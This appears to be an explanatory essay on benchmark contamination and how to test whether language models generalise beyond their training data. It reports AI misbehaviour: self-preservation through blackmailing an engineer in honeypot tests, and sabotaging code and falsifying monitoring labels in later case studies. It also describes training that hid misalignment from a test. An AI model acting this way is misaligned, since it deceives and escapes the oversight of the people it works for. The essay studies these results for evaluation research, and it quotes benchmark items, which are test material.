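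Of the three models, Olmo 3 provides the weakest evidence. After five passes, its clean run was slightly ahead of the run with duplicates on unseen items, at 57.4% against 56.5%. The clean run then fell to 51.0% while the run with duplicates rose to 62.4%, so more than half of the final gap comes from the clean run getting worse. The run with duplicates finished 5 points above the clean run's earlier score. The evidence from the Qwen models is stronger because their clean runs improved and their runs with duplicates were already ahead after five passes.

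The rate is also less natural than it looks. Each seen mystery had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, but there were 125 such mysteries, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. That 5% is the relevant share for an unseen mystery, which has no duplicates of its own. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose problems are very common in training data. A benchmark of less ordinary problems would have far fewer duplicates. However, developers now often generate large numbers of reworded training examples, so the rate in their private data may be higher than in Olmo 3's.

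After training on semantic duplicates, scores on TrueDetective, the control, stayed flat for Olmo 3 but improved modestly for Qwen3. This is weak evidence that some of what Qwen3 learned carried over.

### Changing only the pretraining data

Pretraining a model twice costs far more than fine-tuning it twice, so there are fewer experiments of this kind. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Both models in a pair have 8 billion parameters and were trained in the same way on 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One was also trained on test items from five benchmarks, with each item randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

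The random choice matters because the test questions that leak into ordinary training data may be harder or easier than the rest. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. A clean model gets 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, so it scores 60%. If 40 of the hard questions leak into the training data and the model memorises their answers, its score rises to 84%. Even if a researcher finds every leaked question and removes it from the test, the model still scores 73%, because the remaining test has 50 easy questions and only 10 hard ones.

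Wei and colleagues therefore estimate what the model would have scored on the leaked items:

corrected score = (1/n) Σ [pᵢcᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that item i leaked, cᵢ is the probability that a clean model would get it right, and yᵢ is 1 if the actual model got it right and 0 if not. In the invented test, the 40 leaked questions each have p = 1 and c = 0.4, so they contribute 16 right answers instead of 40, and the corrected score is 60%.

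Wei and colleagues propose a way to estimate p without a second pretraining run. Developers would add a few test items to the training data at known rates and use them to calibrate a detector of memorised text. Ten such items were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors. These detectors work almost perfectly on items that occurred 64 times or more, but hardly better than guessing on items that occurred once. They also depend largely on exact wording, so they would probably miss semantic duplicates.

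If training on leaked items also helps a model with items that did not leak, Wei and colleagues treat the gain as generalisation and leave it in the score, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues treat it as inflation. Which view is right depends on what the score is used to claim. A gain on new murder mysteries is evidence that the model can solve murder mysteries of this kind, but not that it reasons better in general.

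Overlap in pretraining can also raise test scores across languages. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which further pretraining on translations of English benchmarks improved a model's scores on the English originals.

The cleanest experiment that varies overlap in pretraining comes from biology. A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Biologists use such models to find domains, which are sections that recur in many proteins. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences, so they can act as near-duplicates. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* describes large training, validation and test sets with no detectable common ancestry between them. The researchers used this split for both pretraining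 and the later task, then varied only how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test set.

More overlap substantially increased the share of test-set domains that the model found. Its performance on the validation set and its success at predicting missing amino acids hardly changed, so it had not become better at proteins in general. The usual checks during training would not have revealed the effect of the overlap, because they measure performance on data that the extra overlap did not affect.

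### Giving every model the same practice

Someone who compares models from several companies can't retrain them all from scratch, and usually doesn't know what was in their pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest training every model for the test before comparing them. Their analogy is the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and it became an option for all athletes.

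They tested 56 models that had been through pretraining only, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The two benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, the word problems with Janet's ducks. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher the newer models score at equal computation.

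Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematical problems. They also fine-tuned only some copies of the older models on this material, to see whether that would create a similar lead.

| Lead in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
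| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | under 1 | under 1 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further equal practice for all | under 1 | under 1 |

Practice alone can thus produce a lead as large as the one observed, and giving every model the same practice removes it. After equal practice, the gain since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2 and far better than Pythia, whose models did no better than guessing. With equal practice, all three model families followed much the same trend.

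There is good evidence that the newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at its format, which lists lettered options after each question. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually run without listing the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage on these two benchmarks in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats. Removing the lettered options from MMLU nearly eliminated the newer models' lead.

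The GSM8K result can also be read another way, because a model that trains on 600,000 mathematical problems learns mathematics as well as a format. Older models catch up after this training, which shows that they could learn the skill quickly, but not that the newer models lacked it beforehand. The newer model's 19-point lead may therefore be real for someone who wants to use a model as it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are concerned with people who adapt a pretrained model before they use it, and for them the score after the extra training is the better guide.

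Practice also let models with less pretraining score above chance on MMLU. Without it, older models began to do better than guessing at about 10²² calculations of pretraining. After practice with 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth as many. A model that scores near chance may therefore not know how to take the test, which is another reason to distrust a control benchmark on which the model is guessing.

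Giving models equal practice through fine-tuning makes comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't show whether a skill carries over to other tests, and it doesn't remove the advantage of a model that memorised particular items. It also requires access to the models' parameters or some other way to fine-tune them. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different for models from late 2026.

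### Training for a safety test

The same design applies when the test measures behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios in which an AI system could misbehave to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, for example by blackmailing an engineer. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave are called honeypots.

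Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the full account, describe what happened when they trained models to behave better. They began with the obvious approach and generated thousands of scenarios much like the test, keeping only responses in which the model did not misbehave. They also tried a very different data set, which they call difficult advice. In these conversations a user faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model itself has no temptation to resist. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4:

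| Fine-tuning data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1% |

The last two data sets are equally good if judged by this test alone. The control was a separate automated assessment that looks for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots but did not improve results on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did better on the assessment than the models trained on either size of the test-like set. This is shallow generalisation in a test of behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misaligned behaviour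 harder to detect without making it much rarer.

The amount of data can't explain the difference, because the better training set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the larger test-like one. When Kutasov and colleagues cut several of the data sets to 8,000 conversations each, the honeypot results were similar. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the original scenarios, so their pretraining data can't have included descriptions of them.

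The difficult advice data set was not wholly independent of the test, though. The process for writing it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. They also tried many versions of their data sets and could see how each one scored on the honeypots. This makes the honeypots something like a validation set, so the low score on them slightly overstates how well the training generalised. The separate assessment is better evidence that it did generalise.

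The quality of the responses mattered at least as much as the type of situation. In the last step of producing the difficult-advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Someone who compared this weaker version with the best test-like set would have concluded that training close to the test works better. A comparison between training data that resembles the test and data that doesn't therefore needs responses of similar quality in both sets.

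Kutasov and colleagues used training data less similar to the test, namely documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. These were not about blackmail, yet they reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The comparison model had no such extra documents, so the two models differed in the amount of training data as well as its content. They are unsure which features of the stories matter, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. A run with equally many stories on other subjects would help to show whether the subject matters.

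Released models show a similar difference, but the comparison is less controlled because they differ in many ways besides their alignment training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the test, and Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on scenarios like the test, so its score is weaker evidence of generalisation than the later models' scores.

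Even for the later models, the score measures behaviour only in the test's scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic published four new case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

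## Testing when pretraining has already covered the concepts

A researcher can keep every question about peaches out of the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data still mentions peaches many times. Comparing two runs from the same pretrained model shows what fine-tuning added, but not how the model would handle a concept that pretraining didn't cover. To test that, a researcher needs to know what the pretraining data contained, or use questions whose answers it could not have contained.

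### What developers publish

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at the main language models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. All 30 had published scores on public benchmarks, but only nine had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap with the training data. Four had released the data, and five had given overlap figures and explained their method. Zhang and colleagues then contacted the other developers and obtained information about three more models.

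This standard was easy to meet, because Zhang and colleagues did not assess whether a developer's method was any good. They also define overlap as how much of the test data itself appears in the training data. By that definition, a developer could truthfully report no overlap for a test about sparrows after training on thousands of similar questions about robins.

More recent figures are no better. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 releases from 17 model families, up to August 2026, against 24 requirements for disclosing how a model was pretrained. None of the 41 met the requirement on overlap. Figures for a few selected benchmarks did not count, and neither did releasing the data. This requirement is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues used, so the result doesn't mean that reporting collapsed after 2024. Fourteen of the releases came with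 substantial access to training code and data, or with information to help outsiders reproduce them, so researchers can search for overlap themselves.

Later releases often disclosed less than earlier ones. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, and the number of requirements met fell in 11 cases and rose in six. For example, the report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the share of each, but the reports on later Llama models have no equivalent list. All 41 releases have parameters that can be downloaded. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of a yearly rating of AI companies that covers the industry more broadly, lists training data among the subjects on which companies are least open.

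### Getting a model to recite the test

Outsiders can sometimes detect overlap without access to the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test for base models, which have only been through pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. If these match other questions from the benchmark word for word and include the official answers, the model has almost certainly trained on them.

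ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, answered one HumanEval programming problem and then wrote out the next four in order, reproducing the original's misspelling of "example". The table shows how much of three benchmarks each model recited, and each model's average score on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every recited item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | OpenBookQA recited | GSM8K recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
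|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7% after adjustment, and it drops from first place to last. This doesn't prove that it is the weakest of the four, because it could presumably have solved many of the leaked problems without training on them. The adjusted score is therefore a lower limit. Wei and colleagues' correction would be fairer because it credits each leaked item with a clean model's chance of getting it right, but it requires an estimate of that chance.

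A low recitation rate is also weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test items. The researchers counted only exact matches, so they would have missed paraphrases, and a model can learn from a test item without being able to recite it.

### How pretraining text affects the answers

Overlap with pretraining text can influence a model even when that text contains no test items. Peng and colleagues held out whole branches of concepts from fine-tuning, but BERT had still read about those concepts in Wikipedia. On the property task, 78% of fine-tuned BERT's errors were false statements it accepted as true. To find out why, Peng and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the article most similar to each false statement, using BM25, a search-engine formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, with more weight for rare words.

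The higher the BM25 score, the more often BERT accepted the false statement. One example is "Monuments are used for decoration". A Wikipedia article about a temple mentions both the World Monuments Fund and the preservation of painted decoration. A model trained on such text may associate the two words and accept the statement.

This is a correlation, and word co-occurrence may not explain all of it. Peng and colleagues made the false statements by replacing one concept in a true statement with another. If the new concept resembled the old one, the false statement would be both more plausible and more similar to something in Wikipedia. Testing whether people make more mistakes on the same statements would show how much of the pattern comes from plausibility.

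Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, studied pretraining overlap in four models with public training data, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. They broke each test item into runs of seven tokens and counted how often each run occurs in the pretraining data. They graded each run from 1 to 10 by how common it was, and averaged the grades to get the item's popularity, P. For questions with two options, they calculated how much more popular the right option was:

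advantage = (P(right) − P(wrong)) / P(right)

The models generally did better on the half of the items with the higher scores. The difference was up to 20% on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, but small on tests of grammar. Part of the difference may arise because people write true things more often than false ones. A description of the right way to do a household task tends to use more common phrases than a description of a wrong way, so a model that had learned the facts would also do better on items with higher scores.

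Ruzzetti and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because it changed the words and kept the meaning. They replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The synonyms were mostly rarer in the pretraining data. These are the results for OLMo 7B:

| Task | Accuracy, original words (%) | Accuracy, synonyms (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
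| Supply the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) | 70.8 | 54.0 | 16.7 |
| Choose the method that works (PIQA) | 79.2 | 64.6 | 14.6 |
| Choose the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 85.0 | 65.0 | 20.0 |
| Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 69.1 | 62.3 | 6.9 |
| Grammar: determiner and noun | 94.7 | 83.1 | 11.6 |
| Grammar: subject and verb | 89.7 | 76.0 | 13.7 |
| Grammar: reflexive pronouns | 75.8 | 65.2 | 10.6 |
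| Grammar: verbs and their objects | 82.1 | 70.1 | 12.0 |

On PIQA and COPA, where guessing scores 50%, the model lost half or more of its advantage over guessing. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on familiar wording, especially in tasks that need more than grammar. The evidence is weaker for the claim about tasks that need more than grammar, because this model's average fall was not much larger on the first four tasks (14.6 percentage points) than on the four grammar tasks (12.0).

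Verbatim memorisation does not seem to be the cause. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested whether the models could complete each item from its first half, and the results hardly helped to predict which answers would be right. A language model judged that 95% of a sample of altered sentences kept their meaning, but those sentences could still be harder to understand, because a dictionary synonym can be awkward in context. Testing people on the altered sentences would show how much harder they are.

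These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. Researchers don't have the pretraining data for most current models, so they can't repeat the counts. They can still test current models with concepts, questions or problems that could not have appeared in the same form in pretraining.

### Teaching the model invented concepts

A researcher can invent names and facts, confirm that they are new to the model, and train the model on some of them. The researcher then tests it with questions that depend on those facts but did not appear in training. Sobotka and colleagues, for example, used made-up creatures. More recent experiments test whether a model can use facts it has just memorised.

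Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had GPT-4 make up 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as "mother" and "author". In the first phase, a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorised each pair with a meaningless symbol between the names, for example "Gene Finley", the symbol, then "Cody Ross". In the second phase, it trained on some of the same facts as ordinary questions, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. Wu and colleagues then asked about all the facts in other wordings. These are the results for the "author" relation:

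| Passes through the 100 facts in phase one | Facts trained as questions in phase two | Accuracy in new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 35% |
| 6 | 50 | 89% |
| 10 | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 76% |

The model learned what the symbol meant from just one fact in one wording, and applied this to most of the other facts. More memorisation also led to better results, which is evidence against treating memorisation and generalisation as opposites. The model could answer in languages that were not used in the second phase, including German and Japanese.

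However, the model had memorised every fact in the test. Only its understanding of the question carried over, and it already knew from pretraining what a mother or an author is. It did much worse when it had to do more with the facts, such as reverse them. After training on some reversed questions, such as who a given mother's child is, it answered 26% of the other reversed questions correctly, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% when the prompt included the fact.

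The model also struggled to combine two facts, such as who someone's mother is and where that mother studied. Its accuracy was 14% without the memorising phase and 36% after 20 passes. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that memorising helps with reasoning, but the evidence is weak because accuracy was still 14% after 15 passes, and on a multiple-choice version the model scored 16% after both 15 and 20 passes.

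Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, examined the same problem in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took real but obscure facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before fine-tuning, the models answered only about 4% to 6% of a sample correctly. Dai and colleagues taught them the separate facts and then asked two types of question:

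| Type of question | Facts taught | Test question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | The embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3. The drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. | Which drug targets a gene that the embryo expresses? | Mecasermin |
| Shared item | The protein ALB carries acitretin. ALB carries propiolactone. Acitretin can cause tinnitus. | Which protein carries both drugs? | ALB |

After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the facts. They answered 77% to 98% of the shared-item questions correctly, but only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions. The two-step questions are the better test of whether a model can combine facts, because it has to find IGFBP3 and then use it. A model can get the shared-item question right by answering only half of it, since ALB is the memorised answer for each drug separately.

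Dai and colleagues think the model stores the new fact in a place where its reasoning can't use it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and much of the combining of facts seems to happen in the middle layers. The researchers copied the model's internal representation of the first item, here the embryo, from one layer to another. This added no information from outside the model, but it raised accuracy on the two-step questions to between 18% and 54%. Copying the representation of an unrelated fact raised accuracy by only about 7 points in the three models they tested this way.

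The higher figures are upper limits, because Dai and colleagues chose the layers by checking which ones produced right answers. They also changed the fine-tuning to make a middle layer's representation more like a later layer's. This needed no copying during the test and nearly doubled two-step accuracy in two models, and raised it by about a fifth in two others.

A simpler change, letting the largest Qwen model reason in words before answering, also raised its two-step accuracy from 12% to 39%. Requiring an immediate answer in a test may therefore make newly learned facts look less usable than they are.

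The main weakness of this approach is that it teaches facts unnaturally. Pretraining presents a concept in many contexts, while these models saw isolated facts repeatedly. A failure may come from how researchers taught the facts, and may not occur with concepts from pretraining. A success is also limited evidence of generalisation, because only the names are new and the model had already learned the relations in pretraining. Real facts, like those about IGFBP3, add uncertainty because a model that fails to recall a fact may still have learned something related to it.

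### Changing familiar questions

Another approach is to alter a question that the model may have seen. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs and she has nine left to sell at $2 each, so the answer is $18. If the ducks lay 20 eggs instead, the answer becomes $26, and a model that repeats the memorised answer gets it wrong. Changing only the wording, as with the synonyms, keeps the answer at $18 but leaves less familiar text for the model to recognise, which tests whether it depends on the original wording. A model that has memorised the steps can pass both tests.

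MaxxBench applies the first kind of change to 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. It changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the checks to match. One change, for example, requires lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two recent models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

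The models still solved most of the changed tasks, so memorised solutions can't account for most of their success. The lower scores suggest that familiarity helped with the originals, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Making similar changes to tasks that neither model could have seen would show how much difficulty the changes add.

A model's errors can reveal more than its scores. The same paper describes an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks with hidden grading rules. In 23% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the original rule. Even if the edited task were harder, that wouldn't explain why the model followed a rule it was never given and that the task now contradicts.

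*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses variants to measure consistency. Its 544 easy questions come in groups of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each group has one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them.

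The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, the same models averaged 86%. Some of this fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time. So the lower score is not evidence that the variants were harder than the originals, or that the models had memorised the originals, which Kelly and colleagues had newly written.

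The error rate also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture may still recognise a mug. These results are better evidence about models' reliability, especially in vision, than about whether they have learned the concepts.

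### Writing questions after the training data

A researcher can also test the model only on material that appeared after its developer stopped collecting training data. Comparing that score with one on similar, older material gives an estimate of how much overlap helps. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2023, in which OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on CodeForces problems and said there was no contamination. It later emerged that GPT-4 could solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of a set of more recent ones.

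Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the newer problems may have been harder, and ten problems are too few to estimate how much the overlap raised the overall score. A better comparison would match old and new problems on the share of human competitors who solved them.

A newly written question can also cover old content. If someone wrote a question yesterday about whether robins can fly, its answer is already in the training data thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues note the same problem with new tests based on old Wikipedia text. A test of knowledge about new cases needs new facts, such as the results of last month's elections. A model without access to the news can't know those facts, so the question has to supply them and test what the model does with them.

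Such tests soon become contaminated because developers keep training new models on newer data. Some benchmark makers regularly add new questions, but this costs money and makes scores from different years hard to compare. Keeping the questions private helps, although outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted tests can still reach the training data indirectly, for example when a new model is trained on the outputs of an older one.

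### Using problems nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, the training data can't contain the solution. A researcher can therefore give the model an open problem and have experts or a computer check the result. Kelly and colleagues cite an example of recent progress by language models, the formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge reported in 2026. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The formalisation is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

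Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a model could have copied or guessed that it was true, but it could not have copied the proof. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data, and no score on a public benchmark can provide this kind of evidence.

A language model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weaker evidence about new concepts. Mathematicians have written about prime numbers and the hypothesis for more than a century and a half, and the training data would have included much of that work. The proof may combine known techniques in a new way, as proofs by people usually do. Experts would have to trace each main idea through the earlier literature to find out how much of the proof is new.

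People may also contribute to such results. Kelly and colleagues describe recent progress on another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as AI-assisted. To measure a model's own contribution to such work, a researcher would have to record the human's suggestions and test how far the model gets without them.

Testing on open problems also doesn't give a success rate unless someone fixes the list in advance and reports every failure. One proof shows that a model can solve such a problem, but not how often. It also doesn't show that the model will do well on easier tasks, since Kelly and colleagues found that leading models still make mistakes on questions most people would find simple.

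### When broad coverage is the aim

One might object that none of this matters much, because developers pretrain on so much text in order to cover most of the concepts people ask about. A patient who asks about a common illness benefits from a model trained on many texts about it. On this view, the model is good because its training overlaps with its use, and a test without overlap measures an ability few people need.

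Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, provide some evidence that coverage works. They pretrained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on different collections of text and tested them on ten benchmarks. For each pairing of collection and benchmark, they calculated how poorly the word frequencies in training predict those in the test:

mismatch = −Σ p_test(w) × log p_train(w)

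Here p_test(w) and p_train(w) are the shares of word w in the two texts, and the sum covers all words. The mismatch is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in training. These are results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 26 billion tokens:

| Pretraining text | ARC Easy, mismatch | ARC Easy, score | HellaSwag, mismatch | HellaSwag, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
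| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.9 | 11.20 | 40.2 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.2 | 11.06 | 40.8 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.6 | 11.04 | 41.3 |

On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the educational text of FineWeb-Edu had the lowest mismatch and gave the highest score. On HellaSwag, which asks how everyday scenes continue, the order was reversed, although the scores differed by only about a point. The reversal is evidence against the explanation that one collection is better than the others at everything.

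This doesn't prove that word frequencies cause the scores. A text with many science words also teaches science, so models trained on it may have learned more facts, not just more familiar wording. But either explanation supports the objection when the concern is usefulness. Someone building a science tutor should choose the text that covers science, and an overlapping test may be a fair guide to how well the tutor will do on ordinary school questions.

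The objection fails if the claim is that the model can handle new cases. A high score on illnesses well covered in pretraining doesn't show that a model can reason about a newly discovered one, because the model could have reached that score by recalling what others had written. Dai and colleagues found this gap between recall and reasoning in their models, which could recite new biomedical facts almost perfectly but usually failed to combine them.

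What the training data covers matters even when the aim is only to test how useful a model is. ERNIE's pretraining evidently included the HumanEval problems themselves, but programmers will rarely need those exact functions. Good coverage of programming would help them with their own work, but a HumanEval score can't distinguish it from coverage of the test problems. A fairer test would use a sample of programmers' recent requests, without removing those that overlap with the training data.
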